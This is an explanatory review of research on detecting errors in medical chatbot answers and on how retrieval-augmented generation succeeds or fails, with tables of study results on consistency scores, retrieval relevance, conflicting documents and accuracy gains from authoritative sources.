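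The table gives the AUROC of three scores: the confidence stated with the first answer, the agreement among the 20 answers (measured by entropy), and a combined score. For the combined score, the researchers multiplied each option's share of the answers by its average stated confidence and took the highest result.

| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
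| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Agreement between repeated answers was clearly better than stated confidence at revealing errors only for Gemini 3 Pro, whose stated confidence was nearly useless. For the other three models, the differences were small compared with the uncertainty from having only 94 cases. For GPT-5, for example, the interval was 0.61 to 0.83 for stated confidence and 0.65 to 0.86 for agreement.

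Only the combined score separated right from wrong answers significantly in all four models. However, the researchers devised it after collecting the data and tested it on the same cases, which tends to make a new score look better than it is. It still needs to be tested on new cases.

GPT-5 and Claude did better at stating their confidence than the older models described earlier, which reported almost the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The researchers suspect this was partly due to chance, because averaging the confidence over repeated answers made it less informative for both models.

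Majority voting significantly helped only Claude, raising its correct answers from 46 to 52. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, fell from 70 to 68, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that Gemini tended to repeat its errors, which would mean that voting could correct few of them.

Repetition was also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to answer a case once and about 29 minutes to answer it 20 times. Sending the requests at the same time would shorten the wait but not reduce the amount of computation. The scores settled after about ten repeats.

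### Errors that the model repeats

Ganesh and colleagues tested whether common detection methods respond to errors or only to inconsistency. They applied four uncertainty-based methods to the 16 older models described earlier, using three sets of multiple-choice questions. For each method and question set, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and then those of answers that stayed the same across prompts and answers that changed. The difference between stable and changing answers was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 tests, but the difference between right and wrong answers was significant in only 6.

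The results depended on whether models repeated their errors. On TruthfulQA, where they mostly did, none of the four methods separated right from wrong answers. On the medical questions in Med-HALT, where wrong answers often changed, three of the four did. Detecting inconsistency is therefore a reasonable way to find medical errors that come from guessing. Semantic entropy, which was not one of the four methods, also measures variation rather than correctness.

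If newer models guess less, a larger share of their remaining errors may stay the same when a question is repeated. In a recent example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra answered each of the dosing questions from Kousar and colleagues five times. On average, 93.6% of its answers to a question matched the most common one, but only 54.8% of its most common answers were right.

These two figures give a minimum for the number of errors that repetition would miss. If even one of five answers differs, agreement on that question is at most 80%. Average agreement was 93.6%, so the answers can have differed on at most 32% of the questions. The model was wrong on 45.2% of the questions, so it must have given the same wrong answer all five times on at least 13% of them, and the true share could be much higher.

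Consistently approving a prohibited dose is more dangerous than consistently calling it ambiguous. GPT-5.6-terra approved only 14.9% of the prohibited doses, and many of its mistakes were calling a prohibited dose ambiguous. The older GPT-4o-mini was almost as consistent, at 92.6%, but approved 48.2% of the prohibited doses. In one case, it accepted 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total stayed within 4,000 mg, although the limit for a single dose was 1,000 mg. A model that always checks only the daily total will repeat this mistake every time the question is asked.

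Stable errors also limit how far a filter can reduce the error rate. Even the strictest filter, which accepts only answers with zero entropy, lets through the wrong answers among them. In the women's health study, specialists judged about one in ten zero-entropy answers wrong.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this problem in small open-weight models. They chose a target error rate, set the entropy threshold that met it on one group of questions, and applied the threshold to new questions. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, the actual error rate stayed well above targets of 15% or less.

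The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be right. It gave a high risk score to some wrong answers that had zero entropy, and combining it with entropy usually brought the error rate closer to the target. On the hardest of the three datasets, a set of open-ended medical exam questions, combining it with semantic entropy did not reliably do so. The classifier needs access to the model's internals and a supply of questions with known answers, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. Another way to catch a stable error is to compare the answer with a source outside the model.

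## How does retrieval ground an answer, and at which step does it fail?

Retrieval-augmented generation can fail when the system searches for passages, when the model chooses among them, or when it writes the answer. In a large evaluation led by Yale researchers, most of the retrieved passages were irrelevant, the models often cited the wrong ones, and the answers were no more accurate than those written without retrieval. A model may also accept a false passage, or guess when a passage is on topic but doesn't contain the answer.

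### From a question to a grounded answer

Suppose a patient asks, "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" Taking them together raises the risk of serious bleeding, so a good answer is that she shouldn't combine them unless her doctor advises it.

The developer chooses a collection of documents before anyone can ask the question. Official drug labels and guidelines would be enough for this one. A broader collection covers more questions, but it also contains more text that could mislead the model, such as a study of ibuprofen in healthy volunteers.

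A program then splits the documents into passages, often a paragraph or two long. A badly placed split can change what a passage seems to mean. If a leaflet about warfarin has the heading "Do not take these medicines" above a list that includes ibuprofen, a split between the heading and the list produces a passage that mentions ibuprofen without the warning.

Next, the program indexes the passages so that it can search them quickly. One common method, BM25, matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. If n of the N passages in the collection contain a word, a standard version of the formula is:

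weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

If 50 of 10,000 passages contain "warfarin", 100 contain "ibuprofen" and 2,000 contain "safe", the weights are 5.3, 4.6 and 1.6. A passage's score is roughly the sum of the weights of the question's words it contains, excluding very common words such as "is" and "with". BM25 also adjusts for passage length and repeated words. With typical settings, a word that occurs f times in a passage of average length counts for 2.2f/(f + 1.2) times its weight, so three mentions count about 1.6 times as much as one.

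The other common method compares meanings. It turns the question and each passage into embeddings, also called vectors, and scores their similarity with the cosine formula given earlier for comparing answers. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, used vectors of 384 numbers to search medical abstracts. If the vectors had only three numbers, the question's might be (2, 1, 2) and a passage's (1, 2, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has a length of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89.

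The table shows how five invented passages score against the warfarin question. The word-match scores follow from the weights above, and passage B has the vector similarity just calculated. The other vector similarities are made up.

| Passage | Word match | Vector similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A. Ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin. | 9.9 | 0.95 |
| B. Patients on anticoagulants should avoid non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs. | 0 | 0.89 |
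| C. Paracetamol is usually a safe painkiller for people on warfarin. | 6.9 | 0.82 |
| D. Ibuprofen is safe for most healthy adults at up to 1,200 mg a day. | 6.2 | 0.74 |
| E. Warfarin tablets have a different colour for each strength. | 5.3 | 0.51 |

Word matching misses passage B because it does not link warfarin to "anticoagulant" or ibuprofen to "non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug". Vector search finds passage B, but also gives a high score to passage C, which is about a different painkiller. A passage can score high because its subject is close to the question's, even if it does not contain the answer. Many systems therefore combine the two methods, and some add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each of the best candidates and rescores it.

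The system passes the k highest-scoring passages to the model. With vector search and k = 3, these are A, B and C. A larger k makes it more likely that the passages contain the answer, but also adds irrelevant material.

Finally, the model receives the question, the passages and an instruction to answer from them and give references. It should tell the patient to avoid the combination unless her doctor advises it, and cite A and B. But the instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will use the right passage. It could apply the reassurance in C to ibuprofen, or cite A for a claim that A doesn't contain.

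### What experts found at each step

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked retrieval, the choice of evidence and the final answers separately. The researchers put 200 questions to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieval. Half were questions patients sent to an online consultation service, and half were detailed cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question came with a list of statements that a complete answer had to include.

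The experts made 80,502 judgements. They decided whether each passage supported each essential statement, which passages the models' references came from, whether each statement in an answer was true, and whether the answer covered the essential statements.

The collection combined PubMed's biomedical articles, Wikipedia, 18 medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians. MedCPT, a vector search model trained on PubMed searches, retrieved 16 passages for each question. The researchers counted a passage as relevant only if it at least partly supported one essential statement.

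| Result for the top 16 passages | Patients' questions | Exam questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Essential statements covered | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The researchers suggest that the many details in the exam cases, such as the patient's history, made the search less accurate. The top result was irrelevant for 63% of patients' questions and 82% of exam questions, so a system that retrieved only one passage would have done badly on both.

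The models also chose poorly from the retrieved passages. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant ones and Llama-3.1 only 28%, and more than half of the retrieved passages each model cited were irrelevant. Llama-3.1 also added references that the search had not returned, and these made up 38% of its total. The researchers could not verify 77% of these added references, and many had made-up titles or authors.

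Retrieval did not make the answers more accurate. The share of GPT-4o's answers without any factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama-3.1's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. These are drops of 12 and 2 answers out of 200, so chance may account for some of the difference. The share of individual statements that were true fell by less than two percentage points for both models. On the full set of exam questions from which the researchers drew their sample, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.5%, and Llama-3.1's fell from 49.4% to 45.8%. The evidence that this kind of retrieval did much harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help.

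Retrieval seems to have helped when the search found the right passage and the model used it. The next table shows how often answers covered an essential statement without retrieval and with it.

| What happened to the evidence | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The search found support and the model cited it | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| The search found support but the model didn't cite it | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
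| The search found no support | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

The gains in the first row may be somewhat inflated, because a model that cites a passage has probably also repeated its content. That doesn't explain the last row, where Llama-3.1 left out facts it had often included when answering without retrieval. Irrelevant passages may have caused these omissions.

In several of the errors, a true passage led to a wrong answer. When asked for the safest amount of Advil (a brand of ibuprofen) to take at one time, GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg. The retrieved studies used 400 mg as a standard single dose, but they were not about which dose was safest. In another case, GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that didn't fit the case. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both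 models switched from giving the length of the illness to giving the length of the flu season.

One error began in the search. A patient asked whether poison ivy was contagious, and the system retrieved passages about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama-3.1 then described the character.

These results don't show how well a narrower system would work, because a collection of official labels and guidelines could not have returned a comic-book character. Both models date from 2024, and the experts judged the results of only one search model. The experts also agreed only moderately on which statements were true, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed much better on whether passages were relevant (0.76), so the finding that retrieval was poor is more reliable than the finding that factuality changed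 slightly. The same expert judged all four answers to a question, so comparisons between those answers are more reliable than the absolute scores.

Most studies of medical retrieval could not have located these failures because they did not evaluate the search separately from the final answer. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, an August 2026 review by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, found that only 47 of 157 studies had done so.

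### Filtering, rewriting and searching again

Kim, Sohn and colleagues tested two remedies, one for irrelevant passages and one for poor searches. For the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to filter the retrieved passages, using 3,200 pairs of questions and passages that the experts had labelled. The trained model kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of all the passages it kept were relevant. GPT-4o, without this training, kept only 32% of the relevant passages, but 70% of all those it kept were relevant.

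In the second remedy, query reformulation, the model first reasons through the question and writes a preliminary answer, and the system searches with that text instead of the original question. For the warfarin question, the preliminary answer might mention anticoagulants, non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and bleeding, so even a word search would find passage B. In a test on MedQA exam questions, reformulation raised the share of passages that the filter judged relevant from 13% to 32%. However, a wrong preliminary answer could lead the search towards passages that seem to support it.

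The researchers tried both remedies on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with up to 500 questions from each. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with 16 retrieved passages.

| Question set | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | With filtering and reformulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 73.8% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical subjects) | 62.0% | 58.3% | 62.8% |
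| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% |

The combination beat standard retrieval on all five sets. The paper's headline gain for Llama-3.1 is 12 percentage points, on MedMCQA with 32 passages, but standard retrieval with 32 passages accounted for 9.2 of those points. The remedies themselves helped most clearly on MedQA, where standard retrieval slightly reduced accuracy.

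GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, the hardest set, but nothing on the other three, where it already scored well. A stronger model has fewer gaps for retrieval to fill, which is probably even more true of the models of late 2026. The gains were in multiple-choice accuracy, and the experts did not check whether filtering and reformulation reduced false statements in written answers.

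Replacing the search model had less effect. The researchers also tried BM25 and a newer embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, but no search method was best on all five sets. Filtering and reformulation improved results with these methods too.

Some systems search several times. The system in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) collects evidence, identifies what is still missing and searches again. For the warfarin question, a first search might find the bleeding risk, and a second might look for evidence on whether a single tablet matters. If important parts of the question still lack support after the last permitted search, the model declines to answer. The paper tested this design on general questions, not medical ones.

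### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

A retrieved passage can conflict with what the model learned in training. The model should follow the passage if it contains a new guideline that replaces the one the model learned, but not if the passage is wrong. A model that always follows the passage will use the new guideline but will also repeat errors.

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested both cases with 920 items built from 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Each item has one document that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. The models answered with no document, with one of the two, and with both in either order.

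| Model | No document | Correct only | Incorrect only | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |

A correct document raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 20 points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 13. When the model received both, its accuracy was 13 points higher if the correct document came first than if it came second. The order in which a search engine ranks two conflicting pages could therefore change the answer a patient gets.

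The correct answer was "no" for 73.5% of the test items, so a model that always answered "no" would score nearly as well as GPT-4o did without a document. The prompt also told the models to answer from the document, so a model that followed an incorrect document was doing as instructed. But many real retrieval systems give the same instruction.

Meditron3-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with extra medical training, so comparing the two helps isolate the effect of that training. Meditron3 was 21 points more accurate than Llama when given a correct document and 23 points more accurate when given an incorrect one. But the medical version of Qwen2.5-7B followed incorrect documents more often than the original did, so medical training evidently doesn't always make a model less likely to follow them.

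More extreme tests suggest that models often accept evidence that any clinician would question. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 treatment questions and the clinical trials that answered them. They replaced each treatment's name with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance but left the results unchanged, so a trial might report good outcomes from heroin or a bowling ball.

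Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as if the trials were genuine. They could answer "uncertain", and often did when they weren't shown the trials. When the trials were present and the prompt encouraged scepticism, the altered treatments raised the average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. Larger models and those that reason before answering did no better. Warning two small models about implausible evidence made them slightly more uncertain, but they still tended to follow the evidence.

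These answers are faithful but not factual. They are partly defensible because the questions asked what the studies showed, and a correct summary of a false trial reports a false result. A reader could still take an answer without a warning as medical advice. A retrieval system is unlikely to find a published trial of bowling balls, but it could easily supply a withdrawn study or a page with the wrong dose, which would look much more plausible.

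Ordinary medical literature also contains contradictions. Javadi and colleagues asked five open models about medicines, gave them research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, and compared the answers with official Australian medicine leaflets. The paper reports that word overlap with the leaflets fell by an average of 18.2% when the models received the most contradictory abstracts instead of the most relevant ones, but the scores printed for the five models give an average fall of about 12%. Overlap fell by about 9% even with the least contradictory abstracts, so much of the decline probably came from using less relevant text. Word overlap is also a weak measure of accuracy, because a correct answer can use different words from the leaflet.

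### When a passage is related but insufficient

If a passage doesn't contain the answer, the model can answer from what it learned in training, abstain or guess. What it does depends partly on how close the passage is to the subject of the question.

Completely irrelevant passages can make a model abstain even when it could answer correctly without them. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told a model to answer general questions only from the supplied text. When the text was true but irrelevant, the model abstained in all 147 runs. With no text and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% correctly, about six points more than with normal retrieval. For example, it could name the team the American footballer Colin Kaepernick had played for, but replied "Not enough information" when the search did not find the answer. For medical questions, this caution may be worth the loss of some correct answers.

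Closely related passages are more dangerous because they can prompt a guess. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested this with 856 multiple-choice questions about which diseases a drug treats or should not be used for. One question asks which disease lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fats, but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader category. The other options are mostly related diseases, and the model can also choose "Not enough information to tell".

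The next table shows how often three models abstained and how often they were right when they answered. It covers the questions whose wrong options were all related diseases.

| Model | Abstained, family named | Abstained, no disease information | Right when answering, exact disease named | Right when answering, family named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.3% | 83.8% | 95.0% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 18.1% | 45.0% | 83.7% | 45.5% |
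| Granite 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 53.3% |

All three models abstained much less when the passage named the disease's family than when it gave no information about the disease. Some of that gap arose because the questions differed. After adjusting for how the models answered without any passage, the gap averaged 13.8 percentage points. To hold the questions fixed, Rayeed and colleagues also edited passages that had named the exact disease. Abstention was 17.4 points lower when they replaced the disease's name with the family name than when they deleted the sentence, so the family name itself made the models more likely to answer.

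The simple remedies did not work well. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was no more accurate on these passages than the 7-billion-parameter one. The models often assigned high probabilities to their wrong guesses, so filtering by confidence would miss many of them. An instruction to abstain when the passage named only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on such passages, but also by 9.1 points on passages that contained the exact answer.

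The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the danger. When the researchers removed the options from 120 of the questions, models that had read a passage naming only the disease family never gave the exact disease, but they answered with the family in 17.5% to 45% of cases. An answer such as "Lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia" is less specific than the question requires, but true. The test also used only small open models, so it doesn't show how often the best current systems guess.

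Larger models have had a similar problem, at least on general questions. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. Supplying passages lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop was useful, because the passages often contained the answer and overall accuracy rose. But when the context was insufficient, the models gave many wrong answers instead of abstaining.

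A system could refuse to answer whenever its passages score below a relevance threshold. *EidosDoc* (2026), which describes a system for searching non-medical documents, reports that with such a threshold the system correctly refused 98% of questions with insufficient evidence, compared with 94% when GPT-4o decided whether to refuse. But a threshold is less likely to catch a passage that resembles the question without answering it. In the warfarin example, passage C has a similarity of 0.82 to the question, although it is about paracetamol and can't show whether ibuprofen is safe.

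Checking whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question is a more direct test than checking whether they are relevant. Joren and colleagues had a separate model judge whether the passages were sufficient, then combined that judgement with the answering model's stated confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the questions the system still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. The check can't detect a false passage, though, because their definition counts passages as sufficient even if the answer they contain is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found the same weakness in small models, which could follow an instruction to abstain when the answer was missing but not when a plausible wrong answer had replaced it.

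## How much does retrieval from authoritative sources reduce errors?

In several direct comparisons, retrieval from a small, reviewed collection of sources cut hallucinations by three-quarters or more. Its effect on overall accuracy has been smaller and less consistent, and some studies found no gain. In some cases, part of the improvement came from systems declining to answer more questions.

### Reviewed pages compared with Google results

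*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) tested whether the quality of a source matters by keeping the model fixed and changing the source. It compared six chatbots, three running on GPT-4 and three on GPT-3.5. For each model, one chatbot searched the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, whose pages medical professionals write and review. Another used the top ten Google results, and the third had no retrieval.

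The researchers asked each chatbot 62 questions in Japanese that a member of the public might ask. The cancer service's website covered 31 of them. The other 31, which it did not cover, came from common concerns on Yahoo! Answers, a public forum. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained an invented name or term, or an incorrect or unsupported statement that could cause medical harm.

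| Source | Model | Questions answered | Answers with a hallucination | Share of all 62 questions | Share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer service | GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Cancer service | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| Google | GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| Google | GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
| None | GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
| None | GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

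The paper's abstract gives a rate of 6% for GPT-4 with Google, but that figure covers only the 31 questions within the cancer service's scope. The rate was 13% over all 62 questions and 27% among the questions the chatbot answered.

Google results helped mainly on topics that the cancer service also covered. On those topics, GPT-4 hallucinated in 2 of 14 answers with Google, compared with 12 of 31 without retrieval. On the other topics, it hallucinated in 6 of 16 answers with Google, about the same rate as without retrieval (11 of 31). GPT-3.5 hallucinated more often on these other topics with Google (11 of 22) than without retrieval (10 of 31). Many of these questions probably had no well-supported answer for a search engine to find. For example, when asked which mushroom is most effective against cancer, GPT-4 named turkey tail both with Google results and without retrieval.

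The samples are small, so even 0 errors in 22 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. Both models are also old, so their error rates without retrieval are a poor guide to those of current chatbots.

### The cost in unanswered questions

A chatbot can hallucinate less by declining more questions, so its hallucination rate means little without the number of questions it answered. With the cancer service's pages, GPT-4 declined 40 of the 62 questions. Of these, 31 were outside the website's scope, and the prompt had told the chatbots to admit when they didn't know. The other nine were failures, because the website had the information but either the search or the model missed it.

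Refusals lower the hallucination rate over all questions because each refusal counts as a response without a hallucination. They also lower the rate among answered questions if the chatbot declines the questions it would probably get wrong.

Refusals can't explain the whole improvement, though. On the 31 questions that the website covered, GPT-4 hallucinated 12 times without retrieval. With the website, it declined to answer nine of the 31 and never hallucinated. Even if it would otherwise have hallucinated on all nine, refusals would account for only nine of the 12 hallucinations avoided. The retrieved pages therefore probably prevented at least three, and perhaps all 12.

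Whether fewer errors are worth fewer answers depends on how much harm an error does. Without retrieval, GPT-4 gave 39 answers free of hallucination, some of them vague, and 23 that contained one. With retrieval from the cancer service's pages, it gave 22 answers, all free of hallucination. If a hallucinated answer does c times as much harm as a sound answer does good, the net benefit is 39 − 23c without retrieval and 22 with it. Retrieval is therefore better when c is above about 0.74, which seems likely for cancer advice, although a patient who gets no answer may turn to a worse source.

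A refusal can still be useful if it directs the user to another source of help. When a user asked for a hospital in Sapporo that treats bile duct cancer, GPT-3.5 with retrieval from the cancer service's pages replied that it had no such information and suggested a cancer support centre. Without retrieval, both models listed a hospital that doesn't exist.

### Drug labels and prescription errors

Hallucinations can also fall without a large rise in refusals. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had the small open model Qwen3-14B check 213 prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital, first from its own knowledge and then with the official drug labels.

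The system looked up each prescribed drug by its code in a table of 583 entries, instead of using the word or vector search described earlier. It then added the drug's approved uses, dosage, contraindications, interactions and special precautions to the prompt. This method can't retrieve the label of a similar drug by mistake, as long as the codes are right. If the system found no entry, it alerted a pharmacist.

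The labels cut the number of prescriptions with a hallucination from 42 (19.7%) to 10 (4.7%). The hallucination disappeared in 33 prescriptions, remained in nine, and appeared in one that had none before. The model flagged almost as many problems with the labels (94) as without them (101), so the improvement didn't come just from flagging fewer problems. The share of flagged problems that were hallucinated fell from 42% to 11%.

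The labels reduced errors about doses and approved uses much more than errors about drug interactions. Without them, the model made 26 errors about doses or approved uses and invented 16 interactions. With them, it made 10 errors, 8 of which were about interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs. A dose is written on a single label, but the model may have to combine information from several labels to judge an interaction. This fits the earlier point that giving a model facts doesn't necessarily correct its reasoning.

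The true error rates are probably higher, because the reviewers checked only the problems the model flagged. They didn't look for false statements in its explanations of why other prescriptions were acceptable. The sample also contained no clinically significant drug interaction, so the test couldn't show whether the model would catch one.

In the other part of the study, two junior pharmacists reviewed prescriptions with and without the label-based system. With it, their accuracy rose from 82.6% to 97.2%, and they missed 1 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions instead of 28. But they had no AI when working without the system, so this result shows the benefit of the whole system rather than of the labels.

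### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples from the relevant field, is another way to give it specialist knowledge. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) compared it with retrieval in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and questions about recovery from surgery. Three clinical experts judged the answers without knowing which version had produced them.

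| Version | Clinical questions right, out of 120 | Unrelated questions declined, out of 30 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 102 (85.0%) | 0 | 68.0% |
| Retrieval | 110 (91.7%) | 27 | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 109 (90.8%) | 30 | 92.7% |
| Both | 116 (96.7%) | 30 | 97.3% |

In a study by Prabha and colleagues, retrieval raised overall accuracy by 23 percentage points, but this gain is misleading because 27 of the 35 additional correct responses were refusals of questions unrelated to surgery. The researchers had told the enhanced versions to refuse such questions but gave the original model no instructions. On clinical questions, retrieval and fine-tuning did about equally well, and only the combination was significantly better than the original model.

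Even the clinical comparison may favour the enhanced versions. The reference answers came from the same material as the retrieval collection, and the set that the researchers used to tune the systems included the 20 emergency questions. With retrieval, the expert's average hallucination rating improved from 2.3 to 1.3 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). But the answers also got shorter, from an average of 562 words to 113, which left much less room for false claims.

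### When the search finds relevant evidence

Retrieval improves accuracy more when it finds relevant evidence. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 104 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. Average accuracy was 67% without retrieval, 69% with ordinary one-step retrieval and 75% with a system that searched several times.

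The multi-step system first reduces each question to its key concepts. It then searches Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed radiology reference site, for evidence about each answer option, and changes the search terms if necessary. GPT-4o-mini turns the results into a report with evidence for and against each option, and the model under test reads the report before choosing an answer. This process raised the average time per question from 54 seconds to more than five minutes.

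A radiologist judged the retrieved evidence relevant for 48 of the 104 questions (46%), counting it as irrelevant if any of it was incorrect or off-topic. On these 48 questions, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. On the other 56, it rose only from about 66% to 70%, as calculated from the reported averages.

Retrieval can correct wrong answers, but it can also turn right answers into wrong ones. The next table shows both effects for seven models. The last column is calculated from the others. For example, Ministral-8B corrected 27 wrong answers but had only 20 more right answers overall, so 7 right answers must have become wrong.

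| Model | Right without retrieval | Right with multi-step retrieval | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 49 | 69 | 27 | 7 |
| Llama3.3-8B | 65 | 68 | 13 | 10 |
| Mistral Large | 75 | 84 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 79 | 80 | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 83 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 92 | 7 | 0 |
| o3 | 89 | 91 | 3 | 1 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both started with 85 right answers and corrected about the same number of errors. GPT-5 finished with nine more right answers than DeepSeek-R1 because none of its right answers became wrong, while eight of DeepSeek-R1's did.

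Wind and colleagues also report that the system reduced hallucinations, but they define a hallucination as a wrong answer despite relevant retrieved evidence. This can't be measured without retrieval, so they have no baseline to show a reduction. With retrieval, hallucinations occurred on an average of about 9% of all questions, or roughly one in five of those with relevant evidence.

The radiologist's accuracy rose from 51% to 68% with the same reports, which suggests that the reports contained useful information. But some of the small models' gain may have come from GPT-4o-mini, because it had already sorted the evidence for them and is more capable than several of the models tested.

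### Studies that found little or no benefit

Giving a model access to a good guideline doesn't guarantee better answers. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) gave models access to the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline on preventing infective endocarditis, a dangerous heart infection. Each model answered 28 true-or-false questions five times. The questions covered which dental patients need preventive antibiotics, and the choice, dose and timing of the drug.

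The researchers compared three models' results with those from their earlier study without retrieval. GPT-4o was right 78.6% of the time in both studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate with retrieval, but neither decline was statistically significant. When the prompt began with "You are an experienced dentist", retrieval slightly raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini and lowered Claude's, but these differences weren't significant either.

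The study is better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it harmed two models, although later papers cite it as evidence of harm. It used only 28 questions, so a single answer changes a model's score by 3.6 percentage points. The results without retrieval also came from a different period, and the developers may have updated the models in between.

There are several possible reasons. The guideline puts much of its important information in tables, which can lose their structure when software converts them to text and splits them into passages. The guideline is also widely known, so the models had probably learned much of it in training. The scoring may have mattered too, because the researchers marked uncertain answers and refusals as wrong, which would have penalized a model for correctly reporting that its passages didn't contain the answer. This might help explain why Claude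 3.7 Sonnet scored only 42.1% with retrieval, worse than guessing.

Retrieval did seem to fix one kind of error, the use of outdated guidelines. In the earlier study, GPT-4o had cited the 2007 version of the guideline. With retrieval, all ten models identified the 2021 version as the most recent.

Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in the letter *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, argue that such results apply to the whole system, including the prompt and the search settings, rather than to retrieval in general. The study's figures support this, since adding the sentence about being a dentist raised the accuracy of Grok 3 from 74.3% to 90.0%. They also point out that accuracy counts all errors equally, although withholding antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve could be far more harmful than giving them to someone who doesn't need them.

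Other experiments have found little benefit from high-quality text. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues cite one by Vishwanath and others, in which material from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, changed models' accuracy by between −10.3% and +1.9%. In the Yale-led evaluation described earlier, retrieval from a broad medical collection also did not improve accuracy.

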